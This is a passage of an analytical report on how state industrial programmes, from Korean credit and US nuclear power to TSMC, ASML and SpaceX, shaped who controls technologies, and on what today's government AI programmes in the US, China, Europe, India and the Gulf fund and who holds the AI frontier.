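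Choi and colleagues attribute most of the top firms' rise to productivity. The leaders were 2.6 times as productive as other firms in 1972 and 10.9 times as productive in 2011, while their advantage in getting cheap labour and capital fluctuated without a long-run trend. If the leaders had developed like average firms, concentration would have risen by about a fifth as much, but GDP in 2011 would have been 18.9 per cent lower. In a similar calculation, Samsung Electronics alone accounts for 7.3 per cent of GDP. In the March 2026 version, Choi and colleagues put the top firms' contribution to GDP slightly higher, at 20.8 per cent.

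The government's choice of borrowers may still have mattered despite these results, because the model takes each firm's productivity as given. If a cheap loan in 1975 let a firm produce more and learn from it, the calculation for 2011 would count the result as productivity, not favouritism. Choi and Levchenko found lasting gains of this kind in their study of the loans. The state may therefore have decided which firms got the chance to become superstars, even though those firms no longer depended on favours once they had. Nobody has measured how much of the leaders' advantage came from the loans.

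Control moved from the state to the families as the groups grew. As late as 1985, the government destroyed Kukje, a large chaebol, by having the banks cut off its credit, reportedly because its chairman had displeased President Chun Doo-hwan. That threat weakened as the groups learned to raise money abroad and from their own finance companies. According to a VoxDev summary of the research, governments that hold back productive national champions can hurt long-run growth. That may be right, but a country can become richer while a few families gain power over its economy.

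### Reserving a technology for the state

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US government owned all the country's fissionable material and almost every plant that could produce it. A civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over from the Army in January 1947. Information about making bombs or nuclear fuel was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private scientist had worked it out independently. Companies still did much of the work. General Electric ran the Hanford plutonium plant and Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge, but as contractors they owned neither the plants nor the product.

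Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954, partly because it feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would sell power reactors to the world first. Private companies could now build and own reactors under a licence from the Commission, and the government could share civilian technology with friendly countries. The government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964 and leased it to the companies.

After the government gave up its legal monopoly on nuclear reactors, private companies still would not enter the industry until it took on much of the risk. Electricity companies worried that one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's total liability at the combined $560 million.

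Private companies now own most American power reactors, but the government still controls all the nuclear weapons. Since the late 1940s, only the president has had the authority to order a nuclear attack, and he does not need anyone else's agreement. This is the clearest case of a programme leaving lasting power with very few people. That outcome required a law that Congress never repealed, permanent funding and a product that only the government could lawfully buy. But the law could not bind other countries, and the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only four years.

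### Choosing a design

The Navy strongly influenced which civilian reactors the electricity companies bought. It wanted a compact reactor for submarines and chose a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water both to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Westinghouse built the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, which went to sea in 1955. The Navy also tried a General Electric reactor cooled by liquid sodium in another submarine, but replaced it after it leaked.

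Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the naval programme, then took charge of building a civilian power station at Shippingport in Pennsylvania. His team adapted an aircraft-carrier reactor design because that was the fastest option, and the plant was running less than four years after construction began, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*. Westinghouse gained experience that it could sell to electricity companies, and General Electric developed its own light-water design.

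In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, as NEI Magazine's *Pressuring light water* recalls. Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) argues that light-water reactors won largely because of the Navy's early choice and heavy spending on development, although people in the field considered other designs better. His explanation matches Arthur's model, in which an early lead attracts later buyers. Light-water reactors need enriched uranium, and the United States already had huge enrichment plants from the weapons programme. It offered the fuel to European buyers on generous terms, which removed one of the main objections to the design.

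It is harder to establish whether the winning design was worse, because its rivals never got the same amount of money and practice. One rival, gas cooling, did get a serious trial in Britain, which kept it for its second generation of reactors. Those reactors were badly delayed and over budget, and Britain then bought a light-water reactor. Canada did better with reactors that use heavy water.

The Navy's choice of light water locked in the technology for 70 years and gave the firms that built it a head start of perhaps 20 years. More than four-fifths of the world's operating power reactors still use light water, but American manufacturers no longer dominate the industry. France gave up its own gas-cooled design in 1969 and built light-water reactors under a Westinghouse licence until its engineers could manage without one. The Soviet Union also developed a light-water design, and Russia's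 state nuclear company is now the leading exporter of reactors. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 and has had Canadian owners since 2018.

### Buying from newcomers

In 1962 the US government was almost the only buyer of American integrated circuits, or chips, and the biggest early orders were for the guidance systems of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft. According to the economist John Tilton's figures, the average price of a chip fell from $50 that year to $2.33 in 1968. Commercial buyers arrived as the price fell, and by 1968 the government's share of purchases was down to 37 per cent.

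Tilton also compared which firms received the government's research money and which received its orders. In 1959, when the industry mainly made transistors, about 78 per cent of federal research money for semiconductors went to the Bell telephone company's manufacturing arm and eight established makers of vacuum tubes. Newer firms such as Texas Instruments made about 63 per cent of all semiconductor sales and 69 per cent of sales to the military. Officials gave research contracts to companies they knew but bought parts from anyone who could meet the specification. If the government had funded research without also buying parts, it would probably have strengthened the old electronics companies.

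Buying a missile's parts from a new company was risky, since the company might fail or have a bad production run. Military buyers reduced the risk by requiring a supplier to share its design so that another firm could make the same product, a practice called second sourcing. Apollo's computer used a chip designed by Fairchild, which was founded in 1957, and Philco later made large numbers of it. Second sourcing made it safer to buy from newcomers, but it also taught their competitors how to make the product.

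Second sourcing raises costs when firms learn by doing. Suppose costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling of experience and each firm learns only from its own production. Two suppliers that split an order equally will each finish one doubling behind a single supplier that filled the whole order, so their costs will be 25 per cent higher. Sharing the design reduces this penalty because the second firm does not start from nothing.

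A buyer's rule requiring a second supplier can have effects for decades, but only if buyers keep insisting on it or the second firm gets its own rights to the design. When IBM chose an Intel processor for its personal computer in 1981, it wanted a second supplier, so Intel licensed its designs to another American firm, AMD. By the middle of the decade, Intel was strong enough to refuse AMD its next processor, the 386. AMD fought Intel in court for years, kept enough rights to continue, and is still Intel's main rival in that family of processors.

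The early chip programmes left control with many competing firms, and the government's influence shrank along with its share of the market. But newcomers in the United States had other advantages, including engineers who changed jobs easily and investors willing to back new firms. Newcomers also needed permission to use the transistor, which the Bell System owned.

### Forcing an owner to share

The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, consisted of the parent company AT&T, local telephone companies, the manufacturer Western Electric and the research centre Bell Labs, where physicists invented the transistor in 1947. In 1949 the US government sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing firms. The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Bell kept Western Electric, but in return it had to stay out of every business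 except telecommunications and license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, estimated the effect of the free licences using patent citations. Inventors have to cite the earlier patents they build on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. They compared Bell patents with others that had appeared in the same year, covered the same kind of technology and received as many citations before the lawsuit. The two groups were cited at the same rate until 1954. Between 1955 and 1960, other companies cited every 100 Bell patents about 13.5 times a year, 17 per cent more than the roughly 11.5 implied by the comparison group. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their citations by 32 per cent, and larger or older companies by about 6 per cent.

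Nearly all of the increase in innovation came from outside telecommunications. Bell's local companies owned 85 per cent of the country's facilities for local calls, bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A competitor could use Bell's patents to build a better telephone but had almost no one to sell it to. In other industries Bell did not control the customers, so companies could sell what they built with the free patents. The 2020 journal version by Watzinger and colleagues keeps this main conclusion and describes the increase as lasting.

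This is stronger evidence than most case histories provide, because one rule applied to one company's patents in two kinds of market. It still depends on the assumption that free licences would have helped inventors about equally in both markets if Bell had not controlled the buyers. Citations also don't show whether the new inventions made money or reduced anyone's market share.

The transistor is a further test, because Bell licensed it early to avoid antagonising the government during the lawsuit. In April 1952 Bell held a nine-day course for 40 companies, and 30 of them then bought a licence for an advance payment of $25,000. Citations to patents by the transistor's inventors and their collaborators began to rise in 1953 and were about 52 per cent higher than expected up to 1960. They did not jump again in 1956, when the licences became free. Access to a licence on standard terms apparently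 mattered much more to these companies than getting it free. Watzinger and colleagues warn against taking the 52 per cent literally, since no comparison patent is really like the transistor.

Bell escaped a break-up largely because the Defense Department needed it. Bell Labs had developed radar during the war, and the company ran Sandia, one of the main nuclear weapons laboratories. The defense secretary, Charles Wilson, wrote to the attorney general that separating Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". Bell kept control of the telephone network for another quarter of a century. The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and although the Defense Department objected as before, the government broke the company up in the early 1980s.

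### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan's government founded a laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), in 1973. In 1976 ITRI licensed a chipmaking process from the American company RCA, which also trained ITRI's engineers. ITRI transferred staff and technology to two new companies, UMC in 1980 and TSMC in 1987. The government provided about 48 per cent of TSMC's capital, the Dutch electronics company Philips 27.5 per cent, and Taiwanese investors the rest, some under heavy pressure from officials.

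TSMC's first chairman, Morris Chang, decided that the company would make only chips that other companies designed. Customers could therefore share their plans without fear that TSMC would compete with them. This let hundreds of companies, including Nvidia, design and sell chips without owning a factory, while manufacturing became very concentrated. By 2025 TSMC had around 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, and it makes roughly nine-tenths of the most advanced chips.

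State support can't fully explain TSMC's lead, because UMC came out of the same laboratory and had a seven-year start, yet it stopped trying to make the most advanced chips in 2018. A leading factory had come to cost well over $10 billion, and the number of companies at the frontier worldwide fell from more than 20 at the start of the century to three. Public money got TSMC started, but most of the concentration came later, when each new generation was too expensive for all but a few firms.

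The Taiwanese government's stake in TSMC has fallen to about 6 per cent, and foreign investors own most of the shares. TSMC's managers run the company, but two governments can limit what they do. Taiwan restricts the export of the most advanced production methods. The United States can impose broader limits, because TSMC's factories use American equipment. In 2020 US officials extended their export controls to chips made abroad with such equipment, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, a Chinese company that had been one of its largest customers.

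### A laboratory invention that went abroad

TSMC depends on machines that only one company sells to make the most advanced chips. These machines print circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light, which has about a fourteenth the wavelength of the ultraviolet light used in the previous generation. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines have to work in a vacuum and use extremely smooth mirrors instead of lenses.

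Researchers in Japan and at Bell Labs did some of the first experiments in extreme ultraviolet lithography in the 1980s, and three US national laboratories, Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley, developed much of the technology. When federal funding ran short in the mid-1990s, Intel organised a group of chipmakers that paid the laboratories about $250 million to continue, in exchange for the rights to use the results in chipmaking. The group wanted a working machine, whether or not an American company made it. Two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, led the market for older lithography machines, and American officials were reluctant to help them. But in 1999 the officials allowed ASML, a smaller Dutch competitor, to join after it promised to do research and buy components in the United States.

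ASML bought the last significant American maker of such machines in 2001 and a Californian supplier of the light source in 2013. By its own account, it spent more than €6 billion on research before the technology was ready. Chipmakers began using the technology for mass production only around 2019, and ASML is still the only seller.

The United States could have reserved the technology for an American company, but that company would have had to raise similar sums and keep going for 20 years. It might well have failed, leaving nobody in control of a working machine. The United States also kept some influence. In 2019, after American pressure, the Dutch government let ASML's licence to export one of these machines to China lapse. ASML, a foreign firm, controls production, but the Dutch and American governments have much of the control over who can buy the machines.

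### Paying for deliveries to orbit

In 2006 NASA began paying companies to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. It had usually designed vehicles itself and paid contractors their costs plus a profit. Under the new programme, each company designed and owned its vehicle, put in its own money and got a fixed payment for each agreed milestone it reached. NASA chose SpaceX, which Elon Musk had founded in 2002, and Rocketplane Kistler. Kistler failed to raise enough private money, so NASA replaced it with Orbital Sciences.

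In December 2008 NASA ordered cargo flights to the International Space Station, 12 from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion. SpaceX was close to bankruptcy at the time. Its cargo spacecraft reached the station in 2012. The arrangement was cheap for NASA, which calculated that developing SpaceX's rocket in the agency's usual way would have cost about $4 billion. SpaceX reported spending about $390 million on that rocket and a smaller one before it.

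NASA deliberately paid for two suppliers, but one of them now dominates. SpaceX learned to land and reuse its rockets, and in 2025 it made about half of the world's orbital launches. Orbital's successor has had to launch its cargo spacecraft on SpaceX rockets, because its own rocket used Ukrainian and Russian parts that it could no longer get. NASA had the same experience with astronaut flights. In 2014 it awarded Boeing $4.2 billion and SpaceX $2.6 billion to carry crews. SpaceX first did so in 2020, while Boeing's capsule returned without its crew from its first crewed test in 2024.

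Under second sourcing, the military made chip suppliers hand over their designs, whereas NASA paid two companies to develop separate vehicles and let each keep what it learned. NASA's approach probably gave both companies a stronger reason to innovate, but the one that did better had no obligation to help the other catch up.

NASA has saved money and come to depend on SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls. During an argument with President Trump in June 2025, Musk announced that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that takes American crews to the International Space Station, then withdrew the threat within hours. The government could have fought such a decision in court or through its contracts, but it had no other American vehicle ready.

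### Do the rules matter more than the money?

Juhász and colleagues note that economists have argued more about whether governments should support industries than about how they should do it. The method clearly has a large effect on who ends up in control. The US government gave research money for semiconductors mainly to old companies but placed its orders with new ones. Boeing received more money than SpaceX and achieved less. Other firms widely adopted Bell's patented transistor technology once they could license it on standard terms, and making the licences free added little.

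Rules on access and purchasing explain who gets into an industry better than they explain how many firms stay at its frontier. TSMC, ASML and SpaceX all became dominant under fairly open arrangements, because rivals could not match their costs or accumulated experience. Whether a purchasing rule has any effect also depends on how much the government spends. A promise to buy from newcomers would have done little for the chip industry if the government had wanted only a few hundred chips, and SpaceX might not have survived without a large order.

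| Programme | Who holds the capability decades later | Who can still block or limit its use |
|---|---|---|
| Korean credit | A few family groups | South Korea's government, less easily than in the 1980s |
| US nuclear weapons | The US president | Congress, by changing the law or the budget |
| Light-water reactors | Firms in several countries | National nuclear regulators |
| Early American chips | Many firms at first, few at today's frontier | The US government, through export controls |
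| Bell's patents | Many firms outside telephones, and Bell within them until the 1980s | The courts |
| Taiwan's chip programme | TSMC | The governments of Taiwan and the United States |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | ASML | The Dutch and US governments |
| Commercial cargo | SpaceX | The US government, as customer and regulator |

In most of these cases the firm runs the technology day to day, and a government keeps a veto. That veto often comes from supplying something the firm can't replace, such as the American equipment in TSMC's factories. The government that holds it may not be the one that paid for the original programme.

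Eight cases can suggest explanations but are too few to tell which are right. The programmes differ in the rule that allocated control, the amount spent, the cost of staying at the frontier, the number of possible customers and the strength of foreign rivals. Even if each factor had only two values, there would be 32 combinations, and eight cases could cover at most a quarter of them. The cases are also famous, so they may overrepresent successes. People study commercial cargo because of SpaceX, although NASA chose Kistler under the same rules and had to drop it about a year later.

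The rules also depended partly on how powerful the firms already were. Before the Bell settlement, the attorney general invited the company to propose concessions that would do it "no real injury", and the company mainly suggested licensing its patents. If strong companies get rules that suit them, a lenient rule may result from a firm's control as much as cause it.

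## What do today's state AI programmes fund, and who holds the frontier?

In the historical cases, governments paid companies to do much of the work. The main American AI programme partly reverses this, because companies are giving the government computing time and access to models they built with private money. China, the European Union and the Gulf states spend some public money on the capacity to build advanced models, but their programmes are also largely about using AI.

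### What the Genesis Mission pays for

The executive order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 set no defined budget, Scientific American reported at the time. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes a plan to speed up research with AI that would design experiments, run simulations faster and make predictions from federal data. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on research and development, and the mission's director, Darío Gil, wants to double what it gets for that money within a decade, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

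In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) also names 18 national challenges. The Department of Veterans Affairs will use health and genetic records to train models that detect disease earlier, and NASA will search more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. Other projects cover the electricity grid, childhood cancer and the design of weapons parts. None of the 18 aims to build a general-purpose frontier model. The closest is a project on more efficient chips, which could eventually help the companies that build such models.

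Some of the $5 billion depends on budgets that Congress has yet to pass. The Defense Department expected to commit more than $200 million in the 2026 fiscal year and over $1.3 billion in 2027, according to GovConWire, and the National Science Foundation put $380 million into 20 automated laboratories. But both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices, as FedScoop reported in November. It is also unclear how much of the money is new. Gil disputes claims that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

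The Department of Energy has spread its awards widely. Universities lead 168 of the first 278, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations 4, according to its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Companies take part in many projects they don't lead, and make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. The largest award is $60 million over three years for work on nuclear energy. In October the department added 12 larger second-phase awards worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so none of these awards could pay for one.

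Teams typically keep ownership of what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did nearly the opposite, reserving a whole technology for the state. The awards also look less concentrated than the wartime research contracts, of which MIT received 23 per cent by value.

### Companies that lend to the government

On 8 October 2026, 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing resources to the mission. MeriTalk lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, and between $50 million and $100 million each from six other companies. The chip designers Nvidia and AMD account for more than three-fifths of the total. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) notes that the Energy Department has relied heavily on private partners and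 required large teams applying for funding to include one.

October's $2.4 billion in pledges appears to overlap with earlier ones. In July the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from partners, including some direct funding. Together the two figures come to more than $3.2 billion, but by November officials put the total at $2.5 billion. Either the October figure includes most of the July pledges or officials counted the two differently.

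The dollar figures probably also overstate what the companies give up. Suppose a cloud company donates credits for computing that it normally sells for $50 million. If the machines would otherwise have stood idle, the gift costs the company only electricity, staff and wear, perhaps $20 million. It costs the full $50 million only if paying customers would have bought all that computing at normal prices.

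Lending could also bring the companies business later. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reported that Microsoft pledged $60 million in July. Two-thirds of it is cloud and AI credits that researchers can use over three years, and the rest pays for engineering and support. Amazon's cloud business is offering up to $50 million in credits, also over three years. By the time the credits run out, many laboratories may have written their software around one supplier's system and find it expensive to switch. This would be the kind of lock-in Arthur described, except that the supplier would have paid for the early adoption. The programme is too new to know whether this will happen.

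The Energy Department has made similar arrangements for hardware. In October 2025 it announced two supercomputers with AMD at Oak Ridge. Companies would provide the machines and much of the capital, and share the computing time. It also announced Solstice, a system of 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. With a machine of that size, the government could train a large model itself instead of only using other people's. *The Genesis Mission* (2025), an overview page that the department keeps up to date, lists a Genesis Open Models Initiative that opened for applications in August 2026. That may lead to models with a different owner, though probably not to a frontier model soon.

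### Early access and promises of good behaviour

The US government also wants to know what the companies' models can do. An executive order of June 2026 gives it up to 30 days with covered models before developers release them to other trusted partners, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. A rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

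On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each company promises to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't create a government auditor or prescribe a testing method. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, which explains the names of the accord and the task force that followed.

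Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October, starting its 120-day deadline. Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. One of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is setting up a system for AI developers to report breaches and hacks. Under the charter, the task force is also to consider whether the law should require such reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. But members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the task force had no durable strategy backed by Congress.

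These measures give officials more information about frontier models, and perhaps more influence over companies that want federal contracts. They don't give the government ownership of a model, and the accord and the task force add no new legal power to control one, although the task force could recommend such a power.

### China's programmes

China's AI Plus initiative mainly aims to get people and businesses to use AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines covering six broad areas, including industry, consumption and public services. They call for AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent across these areas by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The guidelines also promise support for better models, more computing and open-source software, but the numerical targets are for use.

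State investment funds pay more directly for the industry that supplies AI. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion), and the third phase of the national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The state gets shares in the companies, whereas the American government mostly gets rights to use inventions. Both funds will invest over many years, so their totals aren't comparable with one year's spending. The chip fund is almost six times the size of the AI fund, which suggests Beijing considers chips the more serious bottleneck.

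The effort also includes public computing. Since 2022 China has steered new data centres towards western provinces with cheap electricity, and some cities give smaller firms vouchers for computing time. In 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips, and Reuters reported that they had told state-funded data centres to use domestic ones. Such a rule gives Huawei and other Chinese chip designers customers and experience, as the rule on electric-car batteries once did for CATL and BYD, but Chinese model developers may have to use slower chips in the meantime. Catching up is also harder than it was for batteries because Chinese factories can't buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines.

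### Europe, Britain, India and the Gulf states

The European Union is unusually explicit that its planned AI gigafactories are meant to train very large models. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each, or about €4 billion a site. Under the scheme's rules, EU money can cover up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and participating member states must at least match it. If they only match it, private investors will have to cover about two-thirds of that cost. Europe's best-known model developer, Mistral, is a private French company whose largest shareholder since 2025 has been ASML.

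Britain has bought computers for researchers, including Isambard-AI, a £225 million machine in Bristol that has 5,448 Nvidia chips and draws about 5 megawatts. The government plans to increase public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030 and has set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs British companies. Britain has more influence on the frontier through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading developers' models, often before release, than through these computers and investments.

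India approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Much of it subsidises computing, which start-ups and researchers can rent for less than a dollar an hour per chip. The government has also chosen companies to build Indian models and lent one of them, Sarvam AI, 4,096 Nvidia chips. In February 2026 Sarvam presented a model with 105 billion parameters that works in many Indian languages. Its model-building is on a much smaller scale than that of the leading American developers.

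The Gulf states have put much more money into the frontier, mostly through companies they do not run. Abu Dhabi is building a data-centre campus planned to reach 5 gigawatts, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle are to operate the first gigawatt. The emirate's investment company MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which builds data centres and invested $3 billion in xAI in early 2026. However, the UAE and Saudi Arabia need American permission to import the best chips. In November 2025 the US government allowed Humain and G42, the company building the Abu Dhabi campus, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

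### Public and private money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to figures Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. The $5 billion for Genesis is about 0.7 per cent of that. The comparison is rough because the federal money covers more than one year and pays for scientists and datasets as well as computers, while the companies' total includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

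Genesis is also small compared with earlier American programmes. It amounts to about 0.02 per cent of a year's GDP, whereas NASA alone received 0.7 per cent every year in the mid-1960s. The four companies' planned investment exceeds 2 per cent of US GDP, although they are spending some of it abroad.

Washington's support for the wider industry is larger than the Genesis figure. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States, and in 2025 the government converted part of Intel's share into a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* also mentions billions in federal export finance for American AI infrastructure. Still, the $39 billion, spread over several years, is only about 5 per cent of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026.

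Private money also accounts for much of the difference between the United States and China. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey, found that private AI investment was 23 times as large in the United States as in China, according to The Next Web. The comparison leaves out most of what the Chinese state spends, so the gap in total investment is probably smaller.

### Who owns the models and the machines

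Private companies own the leading models. In late September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the two highest scores, 58 and 56 points, on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 53 earlier that month. China's leading open-weight models also come from companies, including Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points on the same index for its best model. Some Chinese developers have state investors, and China's regulators vet chatbots before the public can use them, so private developers there are still under some state control.

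These scores suggest a bigger gap between the countries than Stanford's AI Index does. The Index puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models at less than 3 per cent, but 46.3 is about 20 per cent below 58. The two figures use different scales and come from different months, and neither shows how long China would need to match what American developers can do today.

Companies also own most of the large computing sites. The research group Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, owned by Elon Musk's xAI, as the world's largest operating AI data centre in September 2026. It uses about 946 megawatts, almost 200 times as much power as Isambard-AI. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that companies' share of AI supercomputing capacity rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The United States had about three-quarters of the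 total and China 15 per cent. Their data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and Chinese machines are particularly hard to count.

### Which programmes aim at frontier models?

| Programme | Main instruments | What the state receives | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | Grants, public data, supercomputers and borrowed models | Research results and rights to use inventions | Using AI in science |
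| China's AI Plus | Targets and policy support | Wider use across the economy | Using AI |
| China's AI and chip funds | Purchases of shares | Part-ownership of suppliers | Building chips and models |
| EU gigafactories | Part-payment for large data centres | A share of the computing time | Building large models |
| British public computing | Supercomputers and investment | Research capacity | Research and support for British firms |
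| IndiaAI Mission | Subsidised computing | Models suited to Indian languages | Building national models and using AI |
| Gulf investments | Sovereign wealth and data centres | Shares and computing sites at home | Building and owning parts of the frontier |

Only programmes that help someone build or run the most advanced systems can directly concentrate frontier capability. The main candidates are China's funds, the European gigafactories and the Gulf investments. National model programmes, such as India's programme and South Korea's model contest, would join them if they got close enough to the frontier. Programmes for using AI can still help the leading developers indirectly by bringing them customers, data and experience. The Genesis Mission, at $5 billion, is too small to do much of this on its own, but AI Plus might because it covers a whole economy.

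State programmes can aim at the frontier without concentrating it. The Chinese funds can invest in many competing firms, and the gigafactories are meant to serve many developers, so either could add competitors if it succeeded. Gulf money is more likely to strengthen companies that already lead, because so much of it goes to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But those companies have had little trouble finding other investors, so the Gulf states may have bought stakes in them without changing who leads.

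## Has state support already decided which AI companies lead?

The clearest evidence that a government has helped AI companies get ahead comes from facial recognition in China, an older branch of AI than the chatbots and agents at today's frontier. Facial-recognition programs learn from many images of faces, and the Chinese police film far more faces than any company can, so a firm that wins a police contract may get training data that its competitors can't buy.

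### What police data did for Chinese firms

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) matched 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms with government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found that only 1,095 had won one. Comparing these firms with the rest would show little about the effect of the data they gained, because a contract also brings money, reputation and contacts. The paper therefore compared two groups of police contractors. One group won its first police contract in prefectures (districts between a province and a county) with many high-resolution surveillance cameras per person, and the other in prefectures with few.

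Three years after their contracts, firms with data-poor contracts had released about 5.8 more commercial products than just before the contract, and firms with data-rich contracts about 7.7 more, after allowing for the industry's general growth. The difference of 1.9 products (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9) is about 20 per cent of what firms had released before their contracts. Firms with data-rich contracts also made 2.9 more products for government customers, an increase of 52 per cent.

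A firm can use the same data, or an algorithm trained on it, for both police and commercial work. Software that follows a suspect from one street camera to the next can also follow a customer around a store. Without this overlap, a police contract could easily have reduced a firm's commercial work, since an engineer can't build systems for the police and for shops at the same time.

The police mostly hired firms that were already ahead. Contract winners had released an average of 22.7 products before their first contract, while firms that never won one released 14.6 over the whole period. Among police contractors, those with data-rich contracts were older and had more capital. These differences don't seem to explain the main result, because the two groups' output was not diverging before the contracts, and the estimate hardly changes when Beraja and colleagues control for them or leave out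 Beijing and Shanghai. So the data probably helped, but it mainly helped firms that were already ahead.

The study by Beraja and colleagues has some important gaps. It measures data by the number of cameras the local government had bought, because nobody outside the contracts knows what data each firm received. It counts products, not sales, and the software that sorted the products by type of customer was right only about 72 per cent of the time. The study warns that giving data to chosen firms could discourage others from entering the industry, but it did not measure whether the industry became more concentrated.

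### Unrest, surveillance and exports

A second study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), connects these purchases with political control. It uses news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Local police bought more facial-recognition technology in the three months after an episode of unrest. To test whether the technology worked, the economists looked at weather that tends to bring people onto the streets. The same weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more of the technology.

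The suppliers gained too. Within two years of its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm had released about 10 more products, an increase of 49 per cent, and its chance of starting to export had tripled. The 49 per cent is larger than the 20 per cent in the earlier study partly because it measures the effect of the whole contract, not just the extra data. Firms without contracts did not seem to lose anything.

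In China, a state programme strengthened a small group's hold on power without visibly harming competing firms, so an index of market concentration would not have shown the effect. But Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. Most of the new products were modest improvements that did not advance the technological frontier.

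### The state as an investor

Chinese governments also buy shares in AI firms. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, traced $184 billion from government venture funds to 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. They define AI firms very broadly, counting about 1.4 million companies whose registered business includes a term such as "big data" or "automation".

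Government funds chose weaker firms than private funds did. At the time of investment, the average privately backed firm had produced about three times as much software as the average government-backed firm. The government-backed firms then grew faster, by around 500 per cent by the end of 2023, but still produced less in total. A firm that starts small can grow at a higher rate and still fall further behind. If one firm goes from two products to 12 and another goes from six to 30, the first has grown by 500 per cent and the second by only 400 per cent, but the second firm's lead has increased from four products to 18.

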